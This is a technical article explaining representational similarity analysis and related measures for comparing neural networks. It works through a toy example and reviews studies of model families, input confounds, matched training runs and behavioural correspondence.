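# Representational similarity analysis of neural networks: what it shows about model similarity and why it does not identify the shared features

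## How representational similarity analysis compares two networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems represent the same set of inputs. Neuroscientists developed it to relate brain activity to computer models, and machine-learning researchers now use it and several related methods to compare artificial neural networks. Each network consists of layers of many simple units. When the network processes an input, every unit produces a number, called its activation. The list of activations in one layer is that layer's representation of the input, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. RSA measures whether inputs that lie close together in one network's space also lie close together in the other's.

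The result is a single number, the RSA score, which is 1 when the two arrangements of points match except for scale and falls as they diverge. Researchers can compute it without knowing or guessing what the networks have learned. If two image classifiers score 0.8, a researcher knows that they arrange images in much the same way, but not which properties of the images produce the agreement. It might be colour or the texture of fur. Properties of the input that a network encodes in its activations are called features, and most of the difficulty in interpreting RSA comes from not being able to tell from the score which features produced it.

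### The problem of matching units

Correlating the responses of the first unit in one network with those of the first unit in the other, the second with the second, and so on does not reliably measure how similar the networks are. The units cannot all be paired if the layers have different widths, say 512 and 768 units. Even when the widths match, the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. Two networks trained from different random weights therefore have no reason to put corresponding units in the same positions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, conclude from this symmetry that a similarity measure should not depend on the order of the units. Reordering the units to match them helps only if corresponding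 units exist. One network may represent colour in a single unit while another spreads it over twenty, each of which also responds to something else.

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same problem when they compare the units of a computer model with the channels of a brain recording, which may be single neurons or the voxels of a functional MRI scan (small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons). Kriegeskorte (2009) points out in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* that a one-to-one mapping between units and channels may not exist, and would be hard to define even if it did. He doubts that a precise neuron-to-neuron mapping exists even between the same brain region in two members of one species. Researchers can fit a mapping statistically, but they generally need a separate set of experimental data to do so.

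Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. For each system they compute a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of stimuli, where a stimulus is an input given to every system being compared. Because the rows and columns stand for stimuli and not units, a layer of 512 units and a layer of 768 units yield tables of the same size with corresponding entries, and so do a network and a patch of visual cortex. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". The geometry in their title is the arrangement of the stimuli in activation space, to the extent that the distances between them determine it.

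Kriegeskorte traces the idea to mathematical psychology, particularly to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970, who compared similarity relations among mental representations with similarity relations among the things represented. Laakso and Cottrell had already compared artificial networks in 2000 by correlating the dissimilarity structures of hidden units in small networks. The 2008 paper added a general framework, with statistical tests, for comparing brain recordings, behaviour and computational models using RDMs. It demonstrated the framework by relating functional MRI data from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area to models of widely varying complexity.

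### The procedure

An analysis begins with the choice of stimuli and layers. The resulting score describes only those two layers on those inputs, and two networks may agree in an early layer but disagree in a late one. Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021), who present *THINGSvision*, a software package for recording activations, recommend that users comparing vision networks with the brain match convolutional or pooling modules to early visual areas and the later, fully connected layers to areas that encode high-level properties.

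Next, the researcher passes every stimulus through both networks and stores the activations of the chosen layers. A convolutional layer produces a three-dimensional block (channels by height by width) for each image, which the researcher usually flattens into one long vector. A language model produces a vector for every word or word fragment, so the researcher must pick one position or average over several. With n stimuli, the result is an n × p₁ matrix X for one network and an n × p₂ matrix Y for the other. Row i must refer to the same stimulus in both matrices. Alphabetical sorting differs between Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, so Muttenthaler and Hebart's software saves the image names in the order of extraction for users to check.

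From each matrix the researcher computes an RDM. Write xᵢ for the representation of stimulus i and xᵢₖ for the activation of unit k. Three distances are common:

- Euclidean distance: d(i, j) = √( Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )
- Cosine distance: d(i, j) = 1 − (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)
- Correlation distance: d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ), where r is the Pearson correlation across units

The Euclidean, cosine and correlation distances are sensitive to different aspects of the activations. If one image evokes the same pattern of activations as another at twice the strength, the Euclidean distance between them is large, while the cosine and correlation distances are zero. The correlation distance also ignores the average activation of the layer, which the cosine distance retains. The correlation distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns through 1 for uncorrelated ones to 2 for exact opposites. A known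 drawback of this distance is that it can be large for two very faint patterns with a small Euclidean distance, because the correlation rescales both before comparing them. Many studies use the squared Euclidean distance because squared distances add up over perpendicular directions. If colour and shape occupy perpendicular directions in a layer, the squared distance between two stimuli is the sum of a colour part and a shape part.

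The last step compares the two RDMs. Each is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so the researcher keeps only the upper triangle, which holds n(n − 1)/2 distances. A set of 92 images, the size in a much-used data set on object vision, gives 4,186 of them. With a and b for the two lists of distances and ā and b̄ for their means, the Pearson version of the score is

score = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (b − b̄)² ).

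The Spearman version replaces each distance with its rank in its own list and then applies the same formula. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations for brain data because a scanner may distort distances nonlinearly, in which case only their order can be trusted. This reason doesn't apply to two artificial networks, whose activations the researcher reads directly, so the choice depends more on what one wants to count as agreement. Spearman's coefficient can also mislead when a model predicts many tied distances. In a simulation where Nili and colleagues knew the true model, it ranked two cruder models above the true one, and both predicted equal distances for many pairs. Kendall's τ_A, another rank coefficient, ranked the true model first.

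Whether a score is high depends on the highest score attainable. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Nili and colleagues estimate how far below with a "noise ceiling". Its upper bound is the average correlation between each subject's RDM and the mean RDM of all subjects, and its lower bound is the same average with each subject left out of the mean used for comparison. Artificial networks have no measurement noise in this sense, so the nearest equivalent of a noise ceiling is the agreement between several copies of one network trained from different random initial weights.

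The other uncertainty comes from the stimuli, which are usually a sample from a much larger set. Ordinary formulas for the error of a correlation do not apply because each stimulus contributes to n − 1 distances, so the distances are not independent. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, draw stimuli from the experiment at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. Some stimuli then appear more than once, and the analysis drops the meaningless zero distances between copies of the same stimulus. To test whether two RDMs are related, researchers repeatedly shuffle the stimulus labels of one and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the original.

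### An example with four stimuli

Most of the difficulties in interpreting RSA scores appear in an example small enough to check by hand, with four stimuli: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

Network A has two units. The first has activation 0 for red and 2 for blue, and the second has activation 0 for circles and 1 for squares, so the network encodes colour with weight 2 and shape with weight 1. The squared distance between the activations for two stimuli is 1² = 1 if they differ only in shape, 2² = 4 if they differ only in colour, and 4 + 1 = 5 if they differ in both.

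Network B has three units and encodes the same features with the same weights, but along directions that don't align with individual units. A change from red to blue adds 2/3, 4/3 and 4/3 to its three units, and a change from circle to square adds 2/3, 1/3 and −2/3. Every unit responds to both colour and shape, so none matches either unit of network A. But the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1, so B is a rotated copy of A inside a larger space.

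Network C has two units like A, with the weights exchanged: colour has weight 1 and shape has weight 2.

| Pair of stimuli | They differ in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | shape | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| red circle, blue circle | colour | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| red square, blue circle | both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| red square, blue square | colour | 4 | 4 | 1 |
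| blue circle, blue square | shape | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Networks A and B have identical columns, so they score exactly 1. No comparison of individual units would have revealed this match.

For A and C the mean distance is 10/3 in both columns. The products of the deviations sum to −2/3 and the squared deviations to 52/3 in each column, so the Pearson score is −2/52, or about −0.04. The two networks encode the same two features and no others, but a reader who saw only this score would probably conclude that they have nothing in common. The Spearman score is 0.50. Both networks place the pairs that differ in colour and shape furthest apart, and disagree about the rest. Pearson's coefficient gives little weight to the agreement, because 5 is only slightly more than 4, and more weight to the disagreement, because 4 is much more than 1. Spearman's coefficient uses ranks, which make the two gaps equal.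 Taking square roots to get plain Euclidean distances changes the Pearson score to −0.16.

The Pearson score here depends on the relative weights of the features. If the weights had been 1.2 and 1 in one network and 1 and 1.2 in the other, the score would have been 0.82, with the same features in both. A network that encodes only colour and a network that encodes only shape score −0.50 on these stimuli. Scores can therefore fall below zero when networks share no features, and a score near zero is possible even when they encode all the same features.

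Four stimuli are far too few for a real analysis. There are 24 ways to shuffle four labels, and 4 of them leave A's distances unchanged (exchanging red with blue throughout, for example), so a perfect match like that of A and B would turn up by chance one time in six. The toolbox that Nili and colleagues released requires at least 20 stimuli to run the shuffling test. More stimuli would make the score of A and C more stable but would not bring it closer to 1, because the score reflects how the networks weight their features, and more data does not change those weights.

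### Related measures

The quickest way to distinguish RSA from related measures is by which changes to a network leave the score unchanged. Pearson RSA on squared Euclidean distances gives the same score after any rotation or reflection of a layer's activations, after adding a constant to each unit, and after multiplying all activations by one common factor. The distances therefore do not fully determine the activations, and what they leave undetermined can be specified mathematically.

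Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the closest relative and, in machine learning, a popular choice. It starts from inner products between stimuli where RSA starts from distances. After subtracting each unit's mean, Kornblith and colleagues define the linear version as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator has two readings. It sums the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, and it also equals the inner product of the two tables of stimulus similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave CKA as it was, just as they do RSA.

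Procrustes alignment rotates and, if needed, reflects one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Its usual normalised form has the same invariances as CKA but measures mismatch differently.

Soft matching compares individual units. It finds the best pairing between the units of the two networks, and if the networks differ in width, it can split a unit's match among several partners. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, but rotating the representation generally does, so the measure is sensitive to what individual units represent.

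Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in one network's activations that a linear regression on the other network's activations explains. It stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network's activations, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. For the predicted network's activations, only rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, so its value can differ depending on which network predicts the other.

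The following table gives the values of these measures for the toy networks. The Procrustes row shows the normalised overlap after the best rotation. In the soft-matching row, units are paired by the correlation of their responses, which also removes any difference in the scale of single units.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score as it was | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Pearson | rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | 1 | −0.04 |
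| RSA, Spearman | the same, and any change that preserves the order of the distances | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes | rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.80 |
| Soft matching | reordering, shifting and positive rescaling of single units | 0.74 | 1 |
| Linear predictivity | any invertible linear change to the predictor | 1 | 1 |

Soft matching gives the opposite result to RSA. It scores C as a perfect match for A, because each has one unit for colour and one for shape, and B as different from both. The Pearson score, CKA and Procrustes share the same invariances but still score A and C at −0.04, 0.47 and 0.80 respectively, so a score means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. The Pearson score and CKA differ partly because they use different baselines. The Pearson score subtracts the average distance from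 every entry, whereas CKA centres the activations and keeps each stimulus's inner product with itself, on which A and C agree.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should distinguish A from C, even though the next layer could undo the difference by adjusting its own weights, so that the network as a whole would compute the same function. One reason is that a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are stimuli, because it gives them all the same value (provided each layer's activations are linearly independent). Some convolutional layers have more units than their training sets have examples. Another reason is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which activations vary most, so a layer trained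 on top of A would tend to pick up colour first and one trained on top of C would tend to pick up shape first. They also find that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large directions of variation, which suggests that how strongly a network encodes each feature is a stable property of what it has learned. These seem good reasons to want a measure that registers how strongly features are encoded, but they don't justify treating a low value as evidence that the features themselves differ.

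### What "feature-agnostic" means

RSA is feature-agnostic, meaning researchers can compute it without deciding beforehand which features the networks encode. By contrast, a common method trains a classifier to predict a category, such as animal or vehicle, from the activations, so the researcher has to define the categories first. Kriegeskorte objects that such an analysis cannot discover which distinctions are sharpest in a representation, because the experimenter has already chosen the distinctions. RSA treats each stimulus individually instead of grouping stimuli into categories.

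The method still relies on assumptions. The researcher has to choose the layer, the distance and the correlation coefficient, and the example shows how much the last two can matter. The choice of stimuli matters most. If the set had contained only red circles and blue squares, colour and shape would have been confounded, meaning that they varied together and no analysis of those stimuli could have told them apart. The stimulus set therefore determines which features can show up in the distances, even though the researcher never explicitly chooses any features.

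RSA can serve as a baseline, a simple first measurement against which to check the claims of a more detailed method, because it is feature-agnostic. Methods that name features have more components that can be wrong. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and both the dictionary and the labels that people attach to its entries can be wrong. If such a method shows that two models share most of their features, the RSA score provides a comparison that takes little compute and depends on neither the dictionary nor the labels. It is mildly reassuring if the two results agree, but a disagreement needs an explanation. One explanation that is easy to overlook is that the models have the same features at different strengths, as networks A and C do.

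The baseline also provides a standard for judging explanations based on named features. Someone who claims that colour and shape account for the similarity of two networks can build an RDM from colour and shape alone and check how well it reproduces the observed distances. Nili and colleagues call reproducing some of them "a very low bar", because many different models will explain part of the variance in any rich set of distances. They argue that progress comes from testing several candidate models against each other.

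### Two readings of "why are these models similar?"

A high score can be explained in two ways that are easy to confuse. A content explanation describes the features the two networks share, for example that both separate images mainly by colour and a little by shape. A training explanation describes what made them similar in the data, the training objective or the architecture, for example that both learned from the same photographs or have the same arrangement of layers.

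Two networks trained with the same recipe presumably share something, but we cannot identify it from the recipe alone. Networks can also share a feature despite different training. For example, two networks may both rely on colour even though one learned from labelled photographs and the other from captions.

RSA and related methods are much better suited to supporting training explanations, because the researcher can manipulate the supposed cause. The researcher keeps the stimuli fixed, changes one aspect of how the networks are built or trained, and checks how the similarity score changes. Muttenthaler and Hebart recommend recording activations from untrained networks with random weights, since any resemblance between such a network and a brain or human behaviour must come from its architecture and not from learning. Kornblith and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the training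 data. They found that wider networks were more similar to each other, and that networks trained on different data sets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

Those results are informative about causes, and the researchers obtained them without identifying a single feature. Other research on vision networks makes it plausible that the early layers agree because both contain detectors for edges and patches of colour. That explanation is about the layers' content, however, and the CKA values support it no more than they support any other set of features that would put the images at the same relative distances.

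## What surveys of trained models show about model families

If the way a network is built and trained shapes its representations, two networks built and trained the same way should score as more similar to each other than two built and trained differently. Researchers can test this on networks that have already been trained. They collect a few dozen, sort them into model families (groups that share an architecture, a training method or a developer's recipe), score every pair, and compare scores within families with scores between them.

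### Thirty-five vision networks in six families

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, made this comparison with 35 vision networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks fall into six families that differ in architecture and training method. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply small local filters across an image, while vision transformers divide it into patches and combine information from all of them. Each of these two types forms two families, one supervised (trained with class labels) and one self-supervised (trained on the images alone). The other two families are hybrids: ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers, and Swin, a transformer design that borrows from CNNs.

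The stimuli were 50 images from each class, or 50,000 in total, which gives about 1.25 billion distances per RDM. The researchers took the penultimate layer of each network and scored every pair of networks with RSA, soft matching, Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity.

They summarised how well each measure separates the families in three ways. D-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, is the gap between the average within-family score and the average between-family score, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

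d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √( ½ (σ²_within + σ²_between) ).

If pairs within a family have an average similarity of 0.8 and pairs across families average 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3. By convention, a value above 2 counts as strong separation. The silhouette coefficient is computed for each network separately as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the network's average distance to the rest of its family and b is its average distance to the other family. It approaches 1 when the network is much closer to its own family and is negative when the network is closer to the other. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen within-family pair scores higher than a randomly chosen between-family pair, so 0.5 is chance.

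| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

RSA comes first on all three, though by very different margins. Its lead looks largest on the silhouette, partly because of the formula. A gap of 0.3 between a and b yields 0.6 if the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, but only 0.375 if they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the result depends on where a measure's scores lie on the scale. ROC-AUC is the fairest of the three for comparing measures because it depends only on the order of the scores. RSA still leads on ROC-AUC, and soft matching and Procrustes are indistinguishable.

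Wu and colleagues conclude that separation improves as a measure allows less freedom in matching one network to another. The three measures that fit a mapping do follow this order. RSA fits no mapping, however, and it ignores almost the same changes to a network as Procrustes does, so strictness can't explain why it separates families better. The toy networks A and C suggest a possible reason: RSA scored them much lower than Procrustes did, and linear predictivity gave them a perfect score. If vision families mostly encode the same features at different strengths, RSA would separate them well and linear predictivity badly, as happened here. But the same numbers would also turn up if the families encoded different features, and nothing in the survey distinguishes the two cases. (Soft matching also gives A and C a perfect score, so its good showing must have some other source, perhaps the way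 features spread over individual units.)

### What the family labels can support

The ranking of measures assumes that a good measure groups networks with the same label, and the researchers chose the labels. They acknowledge that they are "using human intuitions to impose a desideratum", and that networks from different families may sometimes converge on similar representations. If two families had converged, a measure that detected this would score lower than one that separated them by some irrelevant trace of their architecture.

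Some of the measured difference between CNNs and transformers could come from how the researchers read out the activations. For CNNs, they used the pooled features that feed the classifier. For transformers, they averaged over the image patches and left out the separate summary token, which many vision transformers use for classification.

The families also differ greatly in size. Fourteen of the 35 networks are supervised CNNs, and the other families have four or five members each. A family of four contains only six pairs, and those pairs share networks, so they give a poor estimate of variance. The four ConvNeXt networks are one design in four sizes, as are the four Swin networks. Such similar networks tend to produce high scores with little spread, and d′ rises when the spread falls. In the example above, halving both standard deviations would double d′ from 3 to 6. The supervised CNNs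 supply 91 of the 125 within-family pairs, so a ROC-AUC computed over all pairs mainly reflects how well a measure distinguishes pairs within that one family from pairs that cross families.

Architecture and training method also vary together in the survey, which makes it harder to tell which one causes a difference in similarity. Wu and colleagues report that RSA and soft matching reliably separate supervised from self-supervised networks of the same architecture family. Among the CNNs, however, all four self-supervised networks are ResNet-50s (a standard CNN with 50 layers), while the supervised ones are AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five depths of ResNet. Of the 56 pairs that match a supervised CNN with a self-supervised one, only 4 share the same architecture. The other 52 differ in both architecture and training objective, so either could explain a low score. ConvNeXt and Swin appear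 only in supervised form, so the survey includes no comparison of objectives for them.

The survey shows that RSA scores carry information about how a network was made. A high score between two networks in this collection is good evidence that they belong to the same family, but it does not show which aspect of how they were made is responsible for the similarity.

### Combining several measures

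Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used the same 35 networks to examine whether different measures carry different information about families, adding three measures to the original four. Linear CKA reached a d′ of 3.91, close to RSA's 3.95. Two measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible, did worst, at 1.55 and 1.02. They ignore any invertible linear change to either network, so this fits the pattern that measures that ignore more differences between networks separate families poorly. The 2025 paper describes the RSA score as a Spearman correlation between RDMs and the 2026 paper describes it as a Pearson correlation, yet both report exactly 3.95 and 0.56, so one of the descriptions is probably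 wrong.

The researchers then combined all seven measures with Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics. Each measure yields a graph that links similar networks. In each round, the method updates every graph by spreading the average of the other graphs along that graph's links between each network and its five nearest neighbours. This strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones. After several rounds, the method averages the graphs. The fused graph separated the families with a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. A plain average of the measures separated them much less well.

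The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from combining information. Spreading similarity among near neighbours makes tight groups tighter, which lowers the variance in the denominator of d′, and most of the families are about the size of the neighbourhoods. Running the same procedure on RSA alone would show how much of the gain comes from the spreading.

Clustering on RSA scores alone roughly separated CNNs from transformers, but the groups were diffuse. In the fused graph, supervised CNNs and supervised transformers formed separate clusters, but self-supervised ResNets lay closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. ConvNeXt, Swin and transformers trained by masked autoencoding grouped together, although the labels put them in three different families. Masked autoencoding is a self-supervised method in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of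 an image. The clusters of self-supervised networks also changed when CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, replaced ImageNet as the stimulus set, while the supervised clusters stayed the same. Some family boundaries therefore depend on both the measure and the images.

Brain recordings offer a test with less arbitrary labels, because anatomy and function define the regions independently of any similarity score. Wu and colleagues compared functional MRI responses to 1,000 images across ten visual regions in four people, and asked whether a region in one person resembled the same region in another more than it resembled different regions. The measures that preserve distances or the tuning of single units again did better than linear predictivity. This result supports the ranking of the measures more than it supports using that ranking for model families, because vision networks have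 no comparable anatomical map.

### Pathology and language models

Families separate much less clearly in medical imaging. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) examines six large networks that turn small patches of stained tissue images into representations for tasks such as classifying tumours. UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath learned from images alone with variants of DINOv2, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. CONCH, PLIP and KEEP learned to match images with text. The researchers used 50,000 patches from 1,000 slides covering four cancer types, and split them into five batches to see how much the scores varied.

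The highest score, 0.555, was between UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, which share a training method. But UNI2 was also the network least similar to Virchow2, which was trained with the same method. CONCH and KEEP, both trained on images with text, each resembled Prov-GigaPath more than they resembled each other. Only the first of these results is what you would expect from training method alone. The networks also differ in size and learned from different hospitals' slides, so training method may still affect similarity, but not strongly enough to override the other differences.

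Mishra and Lotter also found that, in all six networks, patches from the same slide lay much closer together than patches from different slides. They measured this with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a within-slide distance is smaller than a between-slide distance minus the probability that it is larger. It ranged from 0.60 for CONCH to 0.76 for Prov-GigaPath, where within-slide distances were smaller about 88% of the time. For patches from the same cancer type, it was only 0.12 to 0.21. A shared response to stain colour, which varies from slide to slide, is unlikely to account for much of the agreement between the networks. When they standardised the stain in every patch, the dependence on slides fell by 5.5% to 20.5%, but the scores between networks hardly changed. Other properties of a slide could still account for the agreement.

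For language models, the available evidence concerns overall agreement more than families. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly released in 2024, represent 5,000 common English nouns. It compares each model's similarities between words with the average of the other seven models' similarities. The mean correlation was 0.74, but it depended heavily on the text around the word. It was about 0.8 when each noun appeared in one fixed prompt and 0.57 when the noun's representations were averaged over 50 natural sentences. Comparing a model with an average of others tends to give higher values than comparing two models directly, because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of each. Only two of the eight models, both from Mistral, share a developer, and the study does not test whether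 they resemble each other more than the rest.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Very different networks may have high similarity scores simply because they receive the same stimuli, some of which are more alike than others before any network processes them. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels produce nearly identical activations in the first layer, whatever its filters are. Two networks can therefore represent the same images as similar without having learned anything.

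In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a copy further trained on similar photographs. By this measure, the random networks were more alike, even though the original and its copy should share most of what they had learned.

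Their correction removes from each network's similarity table the part that the input predicts. Let K be the table for one layer of a network and K⁰ the same kind of table computed from the raw pixels. The correction finds the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible in the least-squares sense,

α = Σ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²,

and does the same for the second network. It then compares the two remainders in place of the original tables. For RSA the tables hold squared Euclidean distances and the comparison is a Spearman correlation. CKA needs an extra step that removes negative eigenvalues, because the remainder is no longer a valid table of inner products. In the example, the correction reduced the CKA of the random networks to 0.43 and that of the related networks to 0.72, which restores the expected order.

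In a larger test of the correction, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets from different random weights on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the first of eight blocks of layers, uncorrected RSA picked out 18% of the trained pairs when the random networks were made by adding noise and 88% when they were made by shuffling weights. In the second block, the figures were 0% and 28%. Corrected RSA picked out all the trained pairs in both blocks. From the fourth block on, RSA picked out none, with or without the correction. Corrected CKA still worked in the fourth block, but every method failed by the seventh. The researchers suspect that deep layers really do differ here because the two data sets contain different classes. They also concede that the correction assumes the input's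 influence is linear and additive, which is less plausible in deep layers.

Correcting a similarity score for structure already present in the input changes what the score measures. If two networks have both learned to group images by colour, and the raw pixels already group them that way, the correction removes colour's contribution to the score even though both networks encode it. The corrected score measures only the agreement that goes beyond the input. This is usually what people want to know when they ask what two networks have learned, but the uncorrected score is still a valid description of how similar the networks' geometries are.

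Similarity among the input images is less likely to distort the family survey than comparisons of early layers, because the survey uses penultimate layers, which are far from the pixels. It would also probably raise scores both within and between families, which would hide differences between families more than create them. Still, the 35 networks include no untrained ones, so there is no direct way to tell how much of a given score the images alone would have produced.

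### Matched training runs

Researchers can avoid much of the confounding in surveys by training their own networks and changing one thing at a time. They repeat each condition with several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, and use the agreement between seeds in place of a noise ceiling.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 blocks of layers, on five collections of text with five seeds each. One collection was TinyStories, a set of simple English stories. The other four were Python code, C code, and translations of the same C functions into assembly language and machine code. All the models used the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. Parra compared the models with CKA, using 243 English sentences as stimuli. The table shows the agreement between seeds, averaged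 over the last eight blocks. Its third column gives the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components of the activations. This ratio estimates how many directions carry substantial variance. If three directions share the variance equally, it equals 3.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Highest participation ratio of any block | Passes through the text |
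|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.90 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.81 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 | 6.8 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 | 0.35 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 83 | none |

The training text had a large effect. From the fifth block on, CKA was on average more than 0.3 higher between two models trained on the same text than between two trained on different texts. In the first block the difference was only 0.06. CKA was 0.50 between Python and C models and 0.23 between Python and machine-code models. Among the code collections, C and assembly, which hold the same programs, were the closest pair, at 0.62. The architecture was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences, which support a training explanation much more firmly than the family survey does.

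Two models that had never been trained scored 0.67 on these sentences (last row of the table), almost as high as two assembly models and well above the 0.50 for a Python and a C model. Training on different texts therefore made the Python and C models less alike than they would have been with no training, though the baseline is a single pair of random networks. Without this baseline, 0.50 would look like moderate similarity due to both models being trained on code.

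The machine-code models show a different problem. Their agreement is the second highest, but their activations vary along only about three directions, which leaves little room for them to differ. A few dominant directions can make networks look alike largely regardless of what else they encode. Parra tested for this effect in the RSA scores between models and brain recordings of people reading the same sentences, but not in the scores between models. The TinyStories models had the highest score with the brain recordings, 0.075, against 0.049 for the best of the others. Removing the three leading principal components from every model reduced these scores to 0.042 and 0.030. The TinyStories models still led, but their lead was less than half as large, so the dominant directions accounted for much of it. The lead was also specific to this set of sentences, and on two other data sets the machine-code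 models scored highest.

The experiment does not show which property of the text matters. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which covered the Python collection almost seven times but only about a third of the assembly collection. Nearly two thirds of the Python files are exact duplicates. The stimuli were also English sentences, unlike most of what the code models had seen. For these reasons, Parra declines to attribute the differences to particular programming languages.

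Researchers can vary the training objective in the same way. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks to find the goal in a maze by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Both networks solved the maze, and they saw the same images of it and had the same layers except for the outputs. One learned with DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly.

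The researchers averaged the similarity of chosen pairs of positions instead of correlating two whole RDMs. In the DQN network, positions that are equivalent by the maze's symmetry had similar representations, and positions that merely share the best move did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. These patterns can be told apart because the two kinds of pair overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share the best move, but only 5% of the pairs that share the best move are also symmetric.

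DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns from its current behaviour. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates future reward as DQN does but learns from current behaviour as PPO does. On a smaller maze, its representations followed the DQN pattern, so the objective is the more likely cause. Exactly what the DQN network encodes is less certain. Symmetric positions in this maze also have the same expected future reward, so a network that represented only expected reward would show much the same pattern. In two other tasks, balancing a pole and playing the video game Pong, the methods differed in the same direction, but the difference in symmetry was weaker, especially in Pong.

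Both networks belong to the same family by architecture and task, and both succeed at the task, but their representational distances follow different properties of the maze. A survey that labeled models only by architecture and task would have missed this difference.

### Whether similarity scores track behaviour

A similarity measure can be judged by how well it sorts networks by how they were made, but for many purposes it matters more whether networks with similar representations also behave alike. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared representational and behavioural similarity for 19 vision networks on 20 data sets, which ranged from altered ImageNet pictures to faces and flowers. On each data set, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations. They then measured how much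 each pair of classifiers agreed, for example on which images they got wrong and which classes they confused. Finally, they correlated this agreement with the representational similarity of the same pairs of networks.

| Measure | Mean correlation with behavioural agreement |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

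The measures that preserve distances do best again, but RSA now comes third, behind Procrustes, which it clearly beat in the family survey. The reversal makes sense because architecture barely affected what these networks did. Every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained networks with an average d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 for separating CNNs from transformers. A measure that is very good at telling architectures apart is therefore partly responding to differences that have little effect on behaviour. Which measure is better depends on whether the user wants to recognise how a network was made or predict what it will do.

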